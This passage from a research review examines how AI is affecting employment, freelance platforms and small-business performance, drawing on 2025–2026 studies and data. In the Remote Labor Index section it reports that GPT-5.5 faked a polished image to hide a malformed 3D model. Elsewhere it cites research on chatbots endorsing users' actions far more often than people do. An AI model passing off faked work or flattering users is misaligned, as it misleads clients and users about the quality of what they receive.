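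The latest monthly figures are mixed. PBS News (2026), in *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report*, reports that American employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026 and that the government raised its figures for August and September by a combined 84,000. In November payrolls shrank slightly, though unemployment stayed low. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. Layoff figures could miss this effect if companies stop hiring junior workers instead of laying them off.

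### The whole economy

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracks the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the occupations most exposed to it should lose share. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that these shares were changing a little faster than in the past, but that the faster change began before AI was widely used. It also found no relation between AI exposure and changes in employment or unemployment. An update on October 14, 2026 again found no clear link, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

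The occupational mix may not show changes within an occupation. If accounting firms replaced 5,000 junior accountants with 5,000 experienced ones, accountants' share of workers would stay the same. It would also stay the same if 5,000 accountants left their firms to work for themselves, because the household survey counts the self-employed too.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) use more detailed data from Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to monthly government records and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Even daily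 users showed no effect. Compared with other workplaces, those that encouraged chatbot use did not shrink or change whom they hired.

About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with AI initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. The Danish records end in December 2024, when AI systems could do much less on their own than they can now. Like other comparisons of users and non-users, the study also can't detect effects common to both groups.

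*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) compares 85 groups of US occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. It predicts what share of each group's workers would use AI from the group's exposure to it. For every 10 percentage points of additional predicted use, job postings fell by 2.7 percent, and the share of workers who became unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero. The confidence intervals rule out a fall in postings of more than about 8 percent and a rise in monthly job loss of more than about 0.37 points.

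The limit on job loss still allows a large increase. About 1.1 percent of workers become unemployed in a typical month, so a rise of 0.37 points would be an increase of a third. Hartley and colleagues also found a statistically significant 11 percent fall in postings when they used another exposure measure, which Anthropic based largely on how people use Claude. They distrust that result because companies in trouble may push their staff to use AI, which would make shrinking occupations look exposed. Their postings data end in February 2025 and their job-loss data in late 2025.

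Even so, these estimates are far from what workers fear. American workers in their survey put the chance of losing a job to AI within two years at 20 percent on average, and those who used AI at work put it at 25 percent.

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note from July, track public data on AI's capabilities, investment, adoption, productivity and jobs rather than estimating AI's effect on employment. Investment was booming, but productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI had not pulled further ahead of growth elsewhere. They concluded that the economy was in a "buildout phase" and that effects on workers had not spread beyond certain groups. If that is right, the small effects so far are a poor guide to what will happen once companies have reorganized around AI.

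### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of harm comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers with more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They matched job titles to occupations, sorted these into five groups by AI exposure, and counted the workers of each age in each group.

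From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed groups was thus 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15 percent gap in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, while base pay hardly changed. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere. Young people's employment dropped most in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, and did not drop in the same way where users mostly have it help with their own work.

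Although the gap is large for a 23-year-old programmer, it is small relative to the whole economy. People aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the exposed occupations, so the missing jobs amount to at most 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent over the period, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations.

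Other sources also suggest that starting a career has become harder. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found tentative evidence that fewer people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in highly exposed occupations, according to Palagashvili's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in July 2026. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) reports that job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for highly exposed workers than for others.

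*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among new graduates from the majors most exposed to AI was initially 5 percentage points lower and their earnings 13 percent lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after adding people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. These findings can both be true, because the average for all graduates can stay flat while those from the most exposed majors do worse, and a graduate who settles for a job in a coffee shop counts as employed.

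### Did AI cause the gap?

One objection is that job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in the spring of 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. According to a Brookings review of the research, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet documented this in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, and argue that the timing fits rising interest rates better than AI.

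Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they compare occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates. Their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. But the gap also remains when they leave out technology firms, which had hired heavily during the pandemic.

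That pandemic boom explains some of the later decline. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 percentage points compared with the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by the time ChatGPT was released. The other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, which a return to normal wouldn't explain.

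Another objection is that young people who have little to do with AI are struggling too. Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag, also of the Economic Innovation Group, found that employment had weakened among young adults both with and without college degrees. Employers of all kinds have been slow to hire, and that hurts newcomers most. A general slowdown can explain why young people are struggling, but it doesn't easily explain why those in exposed occupations did so much worse than other young people in the ADP data.

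But national surveys show a smaller difference. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percent in the ADP data but only about 2 percent in the American Community Survey, a more representative survey of households. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show gaps of more than 20 percent. They disagree mainly on education, health and public administration. The ADP result therefore seems sound for office industries but probably overstates the gap for young workers as a whole.

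Remote work is a third possible cause. Experienced staff can work from home easily, but juniors learn less when they rarely see their colleagues, so a company with many remote workers may prefer to hire people who need no training. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied early-career hiring using online professional profiles and job postings, and found its link with AI exposure much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was linked to remote work.

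In the ADP data, accounting for remote work makes little difference. The same pattern appears in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted less junior hiring, so the difference in data probably explains the disagreement. Remote work is still a more serious problem here than interest rates, as it was for Gallacher's figures on new businesses.

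Accounting for education weakens the result most. The table shows how much worse the most exposed fifth of occupations did than the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the ADP data since 2018.

| Factors taken into account | Gap by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 points |
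| All three | 8 points |

Neither of the last two figures is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that AI is best at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. Accounting for education could therefore remove part of AI's effect. But it could also remove the effect of something else, such as the pandemic's disruption of college teaching, and the data can't separate the two effects.

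A further reason for doubt is that employment of young workers in the industries now highly exposed to AI also fell relative to other groups long before chatbots. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used government employment records to compare young and older workers in these industries. Since 2022, employment of the young workers has fallen by about 16 percent relative to the other groups. The same comparison shows a fall of about 15 percent after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after the recession of 2008 and 2009. But after both recessions, employment in the exposed industries fell for older workers too, while this time it seems not to have fallen for them. There has also been no recession since 2020 that could explain the recent fall.

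Evidence from companies that use AI is mixed. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed Danish occupations, but also found that companies adopting chatbots had not caused it. In the United States, Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that firms adopting AI slowed junior hiring. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some American office jobs, but it is unlikely to explain all of the 19 percent gap.

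### What companies report

Asking companies directly avoids some of these problems. Kathryn Bonney and colleagues did this using nationally representative data on American businesses. According to Palagashvili, more than 95 percent of the firms that used AI reported no change in their total number of employees. About 44 percent used it to help workers with their tasks, 10 percent to replace tasks and 11 percent to create new ones.

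These are shares of firms, and most firms are small. Suppose 95 AI-using firms have 10 employees each and change nothing, while five firms with 1,000 employees each cut a tenth of their staff. Then 95 percent of firms would report no change, even though more than 8 percent of the jobs were gone. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the survey result alone doesn't rule it out. A company that hired no graduates, but would have hired five without AI, could also truthfully report no change.

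Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. Goldman also estimates that data-center construction employs 319,000 more people than it would if its earlier trend had continued, though few laid-off graphic designers are likely to take construction jobs.

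The share is higher among the large job cuts that companies announce publicly. In early 2026, companies gave AI as the reason for around 8 percent of these cuts, or about 12,300, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported in *AI may be helping more people start their own businesses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The most dramatic case was Block, a financial technology company that laid off around half its staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools were "enabling a new way of working". Critics accused Block of "AI washing", or blaming AI for cuts it needed to make anyway because it had overhired during the pandemic. Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer, denied this.

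Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and executives have a reason to exaggerate AI's role. According to the Brookings review, a chief executive can announce cuts due to AI with more pride than cuts due to overhiring. A company might also lay people off to pay for AI chips rather than because AI is doing their work.

A count of layoffs by stated reason can also be too low. Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January 2026, bringing its total since October 2025 to more than 30,000, as Fortune (2026) reported. It was investing heavily in AI at the time but attributed the cuts to reducing bureaucracy, so the count would leave them out even if AI had played a part. No count of layoffs includes jobs that companies never filled, where the ADP data show the largest effect.

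### Workers whom payrolls can't show

Payroll records also can't show whether a young person who is missing from them has no work or is freelancing or running a business, as Palagashvili told the senators. The ADP sample leaves out the self-employed and includes few firms with under 10 employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing entry-level jobs may have moved to new, smaller businesses that their data cover poorly.

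Here is how the same loss of one payroll job would appear in three kinds of data.

| What happens | Payroll records | Household survey | Count of AI layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company dismisses an analyst, who looks for work | One job fewer | Unemployed | Included if the company publicly blames AI |
| A company leaves a junior post empty, and a graduate keeps looking | One job fewer | Unemployed | Not included |
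| A company leaves a junior post empty, and a graduate freelances | One job fewer | Employed | Not included |
| An analyst quits to consult alone, and nobody replaces her | One job fewer | Employed | Not included |

People who expect mass unemployment would predict the first two rows, and people who hope for mass self-employment would predict the last. All four rows look the same in payroll records. The household survey distinguishes them better, but it counts the graduate in the third row as employed even if she earns $50 a week. It also interviews too few 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations to give precise results.

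The much larger American Community Survey allows a rough test of how many missing young workers had become self-employed. If many had, the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations would be wider among employees than among all workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found a gap of 1.9 percent among full-time employees and 2.2 percent among all young workers. This result suggests that not many had become self-employed by 2024. Both estimates are imprecise, though, and most of the divergence in solo business applications that Palagashvili found came later.

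Older workers are more likely than new graduates to have the clients and savings to work alone. If AI were leading many experienced consultants and accountants to leave their firms, payroll employment in exposed occupations should have weakened among people in their late thirties and forties, unless employers replaced everyone who left. Instead, it grew by about 10 percent in the ADP data from late 2022 to June 2026, and workers of all ages became less likely to leave their jobs. The roughly 14,000 additional solo management analysts implied by Palagashvili's figures would be far too few to affect these totals noticeably, but the totals would probably look different if experienced staff had left in large numbers to start one-person businesses.

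## What happens to freelancers when AI can do their work?

In the earlier example, AI made it worthwhile for a consultant to work alone by cutting her support costs from $60,000 to $15,000 a year. The $45,000 she saves would have gone to freelance researchers, designers and bookkeepers. Her clients can use AI too, and if it gives them a good enough market analysis, they may not need her either. The main objection to the prediction of mass self-employment is that an AI system that replaces a professional's staff may also replace the professional.

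Online freelance platforms should show this effect early because clients there hire people for short, separate tasks and can stop whenever they like. Ordinary employment contracts are slower to change, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains. A shop owner can get her product descriptions from ChatGPT instead of posting the job, without laying anyone off.

### Early evidence from the platforms

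Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest platforms, from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who sold writing, editing or proofreading with people in occupations where ChatGPT was less useful. After ChatGPT's release, the writers got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less than they otherwise would have. Designers and artists lost almost exactly as much after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. The second drop affected different people at a different time, so a slump in demand for writing can't explain both.

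The average freelancer in the data earned about $200 a month on Upwork, so a 5.2 percent loss was around $10. But the data cover just five months after ChatGPT's release. They also leave out anyone who had closed their account by April 2023, including people who quit for lack of work. And they don't show whether freelancers found work elsewhere.

Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that freelance job posts for writing and coding work that AI could automate fell by 21 percent relative to posts for more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators arrived, according to *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026).

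Job postings can fall a lot while each remaining freelancer loses little work, if other freelancers leave. Suppose clients post 100 writing jobs a month and 50 writers share them. If posts fall to 79 and ten writers leave, the other 40 still get almost two jobs each, as before. The supply of freelancers does seem to have shrunk. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), by Jing Liu and colleagues, reports that fewer new freelancers entered text and coding work on Upwork. A study that follows only the people who stayed will therefore understate the damage.

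*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes a study by Ole Teutloff and colleagues that separated work AI could replace from work AI makes more valuable. Demand for writing and translation fell, most sharply for short jobs. In fields such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices.

### Platform results in 2025 and 2026

Freelance job postings kept falling as AI improved. Vollna, a company that tracks Upwork, analyzed more than 2.2 million posts from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 main categories, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据* (2026) ("Digging Through the Freelance Platforms' Data"). Total postings fell by 19.1 percent in the first half of 2026.

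These counts have no comparison group, so they also reflect anything else that hurt Upwork. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA studied 49,610 Upwork freelancers and nearly 2.3 million completed contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They found that demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7 percent, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Their figure may be smaller partly because many posts never lead to a contract.

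Fiverr, a rival platform known for small fixed-price jobs, has shrunk faster. Its marketplace revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 24.7 percent lower than a year earlier, according to *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026). The number of active buyers fell by 25.8 percent to 2.4 million, while average spending per buyer rose by 12.9 percent to $373. Together, those changes imply that buyers spent about 16 percent less in total. The average could have risen without any buyer spending more, if the buyers who left were those who spent little, such as $50 on a logo.

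Upwork has held up better. Clients spent $914 million on the platform in the third quarter, and spending per client reached a record $5,418, according to Upwork (2026). But its revenue fell to $186 million from $191.7 million the quarter before. In August it had cut its revenue forecast for the year from $775 million to $740 million, according to StockStory's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upwork’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026).

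Both companies say that AI has taken over some simple work, but they also blame changes in online search. People who once found a freelancer through Google now ask an AI assistant and may never see the platform. Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, told investors, "It is not a talent problem. It is a funnel problem." An executive has good reason to prefer this explanation, since a company can buy new advertising more easily than it can revive demand for copywriters. Still, it probably explains the loss of some buyers, and a few of them may still hire freelancers they find elsewhere.

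The shift from search engines to AI assistants poorly explains why some types of freelance work have declined more than others. Writing was already declining relative to other categories in early 2023, before AI assistants had replaced much searching, and recent losses differ greatly by the kind and size of job.

| Kind of work | Change on a year earlier | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing posts, Upwork | Down 32% | 2025 | Huxiu |
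| IT and networking posts, Upwork | Down 27% | 2025 | Huxiu |
| Translation posts, Upwork | Down 20% | 2025 | Huxiu |
| Entry-level posts, Upwork | Down 29.3% | First half of 2026 | Huxiu |
| Contracts of $100,000 or more, Upwork | Up 7% | Third quarter of 2026 | Upwork |
| Programming and design projects of $1,000 or more, Fiverr | Up about 15% | Third quarter of 2026 | Edgeman |
| Spending on freelancers with AI skills, Upwork | Up 55% | Third quarter of 2026 | Upwork |

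The kinds of freelance work that are growing are still a small share of the total. Projects of $1,000 or more make up 16 percent of the value of completed projects on Fiverr, so even if that whole category grew by 15 percent, it would add only about 2 percent to the total. Freelancers with AI skills account for 12 percent of spending on Upwork. Some of that group's growth may also be relabeling, since a web developer could join it by adding AI to her profile without changing what she does.

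### Can AI agents finish a freelance project alone?

Falling demand doesn't show whether AI can do a freelancer's whole job or only the easy parts. The Remote Labor Index tests this by giving AI agents real freelance projects. The 4 percent success rate that Tawil cites comes from this index and is now badly out of date.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes how the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the index from 240 projects supplied by experienced Upwork freelancers. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and paid $200. Three evaluators compare the AI agent's work with the freelancer's, and the agent passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects the agent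 passes.

When *Remote Labor Index* came out in October 2025, the best agent had a pass rate of 2.5 percent. Many agents produced amateurish drawings, cut-off videos or corrupt files. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest leading score, 41.3 percent, in November 2026, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

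Better models account for only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that agents in the mid-2026 tests also had more software, bigger budgets and a second agent to criticize drafts. But clients can use those improvements too.

A rise in AI's success rate from 16 to 41 percent can change whether a client should try AI before hiring a freelancer. Suppose she pays $50 for an AI attempt and, if it fails, hires a freelancer for the usual $200. If AI succeeds 16 percent of the time, she spends $218 on average, so she should hire the freelancer straight away. At 41 percent, she spends $168 on average, so she should try AI first. She breaks even at 25 percent. If the attempt costs $150, which was the budget limit for Fable 5 on each project, she breaks even at 75 percent.

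This calculation assumes that she can recognize a failure. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 built a malformed model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture, which would have fooled anyone who didn't look at the model. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3 percent. A client who can't open the files properly might also accept failed work, so she may prefer to pay someone who can check it.

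Taking on longer projects may not protect freelancers. In the mid-2026 results, agents succeeded about as often on projects that took a person many hours as on short ones. They finished some long coding and digital art projects within minutes but couldn't transcribe music, which a trained musician can do quickly. The growth of large contracts on Upwork and Fiverr therefore probably has less to do with their length than with other features, such as vague requirements and the consequences of mistakes.

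The index excludes projects that involve talking with the client, physical work, or results that take months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that even a high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Hong's test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) supports their argument. She gave six models tasks from her own organization, the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

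### Why some freelance work held up

Clients have cut back most on work they can describe in a few lines and check at a glance. A café owner can ask AI to translate a menu, read it and ask again if it sounds odd. Upwork's management said in early 2026 that AI was hitting contracts of $500 or less, and many of those are for jobs like this.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compares what people ask ChatGPT to do with what clients post on Upwork. Graphic design, video and animation, software testing, and web and mobile development make up much larger shares of Upwork posts than of ChatGPT conversations. Clients still hire people for this work, perhaps because a usable app or video takes more than one chatbot answer. This may change, since images and some audio work were among the first projects AI agents completed in the Remote Labor Index.

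Other freelancers gain because businesses need help using AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, which presents joint research with Upwork, reports that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours, though both companies profit if clients believe that AI creates freelance work. Huxiu's figures suggest that competition is already reducing pay for this work. In early 2026, Upwork had 90 percent more contracts for generative AI and creative production than a year earlier, but the average contract paid 13 percent less. Demand still grew, since total pay rose by about 65 percent.

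Trust and legal liability may explain some of the rest. A company that needs a supply contract translated may want a person who will answer for a wrong clause, even if AI translates it equally well. The platform studies measured jobs, pay and postings, so they don't show how much clients pay for this accountability. Offering it is also a limited advantage for someone working alone, who can't absorb the cost of a serious mistake as easily as a large firm can.

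### Did skill or reputation protect freelancers?

Hui and colleagues found that being a good freelancer did not protect people from losing work, whether quality was measured by past earnings and employment, client feedback, hourly rates or the skill that earlier jobs required. There was some evidence that the best freelancers lost more. One possible reason is that AI narrowed the gap between good and average writers. If an average writer with ChatGPT can produce decent copy, fewer clients will pay extra for a very good writer.

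Siddiq and Zhang found a similar pattern in their longer study. After ChatGPT's release, a freelancer's profile, education, work history and client ratings together became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who would get hired in exposed fields. The hourly rate became more useful, and demand shifted toward cheaper freelancers.

Beginners have done badly too. According to Huxiu, entry-level projects fell from nearly 15 percent of Upwork posts in 2024 to less than 9 percent in 2025, and then fell faster than other posts in 2026. Even in newer AI work, clients wanted experts for almost half of the IT and networking projects. Without small first jobs, beginners can't easily collect the ratings that help them win bigger ones.

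Experience therefore helped freelancers whose expertise AI lacked or made more valuable, such as the skilled machine-learning programmers in Teutloff's data, but did little for those who were better at something AI had learned to do adequately. Demand could rise for a top-rated AI engineer and fall for a copywriter with equally good reviews.

Using AI doesn't solve this problem for freelancers. *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, describes an "adoption bind" in which they work with the same tools that clients can use instead of hiring them. About three-quarters of freelancers on Fiverr already use AI, so it gives few of them an advantage. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) warns that freelancers who mostly check AI output may lose their own skills, and that falling pay leaves them less time to learn new ones. They would then gradually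 get worse at checking AI output, which clients still pay them to do.

### What this means for people who sell to companies

Work through online platforms is a small and unusual part of self-employment. Upwork is currently handling about $3.7 billion of work a year worldwide, enough to pay 61,000 people $60,000 each before fees. The United States alone has 16.5 million self-employed people. Many of them, such as local accountants, already have their clients' trust, which freelancers on a platform have to build with strangers.

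Solo self-employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by 20 percent in Palagashvili's data, while platform work shrank. People with established clients may be leaving firms to work for those clients directly, but more people may also be competing for less work.

Freelancers who sell finished logos, articles or translations to companies now compete with software those companies already pay for. Going by the platform data, prospects seem better for freelancers who work out what a client needs, fit AI into the client's operations, or take responsibility for the result. Huxiu describes a senior marketing consultant who used AI to serve twice as many clients and raised her hourly rate by 20 percent. But unless demand for marketing advice grew, her new clients came from other consultants.

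AI agents could also become a source of work for freelancers. Since August 2026, they have been able to search for freelancers and draft job posts on Upwork. The value of work that started this way more than doubled in October, but Upwork hasn't said how small it was before that.

For now, the growing categories could support only a few thousand full-time freelancers. Upwork clients spend about $450 million a year on people with AI skills, enough to pay 7,500 of them $60,000 each. The move to larger projects also divides the work among fewer people. Ten $200 jobs can give ten people some extra income, but a $2,000 project usually goes to one person or an agency.

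## Does AI help small businesses succeed, and which owners gain?

A translator who loses her clients to AI could use it to start a different business, but she would have to decide what to sell, what to charge and how to find customers. Many experiments have tested AI on set tasks, such as writing a press release, but only a few have tested whether it helps a business make more money. The best-known of these found no gain for the average owner.

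### An AI adviser for business owners in Kenya

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small and medium businesses in Kenya through Facebook advertisements. Their businesses included fast-food joints, poultry farms and internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the group to about $340 near the top.

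The researchers gave 322 randomly chosen owners free access to a WhatsApp adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. An owner could ask how to raise healthy chickens or motivate staff, and get three to five suggestions with explanations. The other owners received a written business guide as a placebo, because earlier research had found that such guides have almost no effect. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed all the owners four times about revenue and profit, and 97 percent answered every time.

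On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on owners' results. The largest estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, a unit based on how much results normally vary between owners, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. The Kenyan data therefore rule out an average gain of 0.40, which is about the largest found in experiments on set tasks.

The average combined opposite effects on weaker and stronger owners. As planned in advance, the researchers split the owners at the median of their earlier performance. According to the final version of the paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the weaker half did nearly 10 percent worse because of the AI, while the stronger half may have done over 15 percent better. For an owner making $340 a month, 15 percent is about $50. The evidence is firmer for the loss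 than for the gain. In the 2024 version, the confidence interval for the stronger half ran from a slight loss to a large gain, though the difference between the halves was statistically significant.

Weaker and stronger owners asked about as many questions, on similar topics, and got similar advice. A model trained to guess from an owner's questions which group she belonged to did no better than chance. But each owner received about 24 suggestions and had to choose among them. When describing recent changes to their business, 39 percent of weaker owners without the AI mentioned discounts or advertising. Among weaker owners with the AI, the share was about 12 percentage points higher. Stronger owners made changes that suited their own business. One found a backup power source for blackouts, and another started renting out gaming accessories in a cyber café.

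Discounts can easily reduce profit. For example, a café owner who sells 100 meals a day at $2 each, with ingredients that cost $1.50 a meal, makes $50 a day. If she cuts the price by a tenth, she makes 30 cents a meal and has to sell 167 meals to earn the same. If she sells only 120, her profit falls to $36.

Otis and colleagues found this explanation by exploring the owners' messages and survey answers afterwards, so it's less certain than the result itself. But it helps explain why the result differs from the evidence on freelancers, where AI seems to have narrowed the gap between good and average writers. A freelancer's client decides what she should write, but a business owner has to decide which tasks are worth doing. AI could therefore improve a mediocre copywriter's work while making her worse at running a copywriting business.

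GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and is far behind current AI systems. It could only answer questions, and its only information about a business was what the owner typed. A current AI agent could read the café's sales records and warn the owner that a discount would lose money, but it could also help her carry out a bad plan faster. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026), a review of 112 studies, cites research on 11 AI models that endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The 10 percent loss is therefore a poor guide to the effect of today's AI, but owners still have to judge the advice it gives.

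### Startups that learned where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tested more recent AI on 515 startups in a training program that the business school INSEAD ran in the fall of 2025. Buteau describes the design in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. Every startup got about $25,000 worth of AI credits and tools, and three hours of technical training a week. The two groups differed only in what they were taught in a weekly one-hour workshop. One group of 260 startups learned standard business skills, such as how to profile customers. The other 255 studied companies that had reorganized their work around AI, including one that had automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers.

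The experiment therefore tests whether founders who already have AI gain from learning where to use it, rather than comparing startups with and without AI.

| Outcome | Startups that studied the AI cases, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Likelihood of gaining paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less |
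| Demand for labor | No change |

These are large effects for ten weeks of workshops. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup that used AI to price bids and check whether they complied with the rules. The startup hired no technical staff and went from no revenue to $40,000 from four customers during the program.

The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups. Suppose nine startups earn $1,000 each and one earns $20,000, for an average of $2,900. If the top startup instead earns $50,000, the average roughly doubles to $5,900, although the other nine earn no more than before. A typical founder should therefore expect much less than a near-doubling of revenue. In Kenya, the owners who gained were already doing well before the experiment. The startup result instead compares founders by how they ended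 up. The most successful founders who studied the AI cases finished further ahead than the most successful founders who didn't, but some of them may have started out weak.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the revenue figure. The researchers' advance plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), lists revenue as a secondary outcome; the main ones were the number of AI uses, an index of progress and survival six months after the program. Founders also reported much of the data themselves. The workshops may also have changed more than how founders used AI. One workshop case described a company that had put off raising venture capital, and that example alone could have led founders to ask investors for less.

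The most relevant finding for one-person businesses is that the startups sold more without wanting more staff, which fits the idea that AI can replace hiring. But they didn't want fewer staff either, and most founders who join such a program hope to build more than a job for themselves.

Small businesses can also gain when someone else decides how to use the AI. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomized trials on an online retail platform with hundreds of thousands of sellers, most of them small businesses. The platform added AI to several services, such as answering shoppers' questions and writing product descriptions. Sales rose by between zero and about 16 percent, depending on the service, and smaller and newer sellers gained most. This reverses the Kenyan pattern, perhaps because these sellers didn't have to choose among suggestions. They may have taken some of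 their extra sales from sellers on other platforms.

Other trials could test whether weaker owners mainly need guidance. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025) describes a planned trial in Chile that would use examples involving AI to teach owners of very small businesses marketing, record-keeping and financial planning. Another registered trial, *AI Adoption*, covers 300 to 400 small and medium businesses. All attend a workshop, some also get a paid AI tool for a year, and others get the tool and nine months of consulting. If only the businesses with a consultant do better, cheap AI alone won't be enough for many owners.

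### Falling revenue for typical founders

The startup experiment found the largest gains at the top, and a similar gap has widened among people who start companies alone. Carey analyzed companies that solo founders set up through Stripe Atlas, the payment company's incorporation service. Median revenue in the first six months was 23 percent lower in 2025 than a year earlier, while revenue in the top tenth was 19 percent higher. Founders in the top tenth made about 34 times as much as the median founder four years ago and 61 times as much in 2025.

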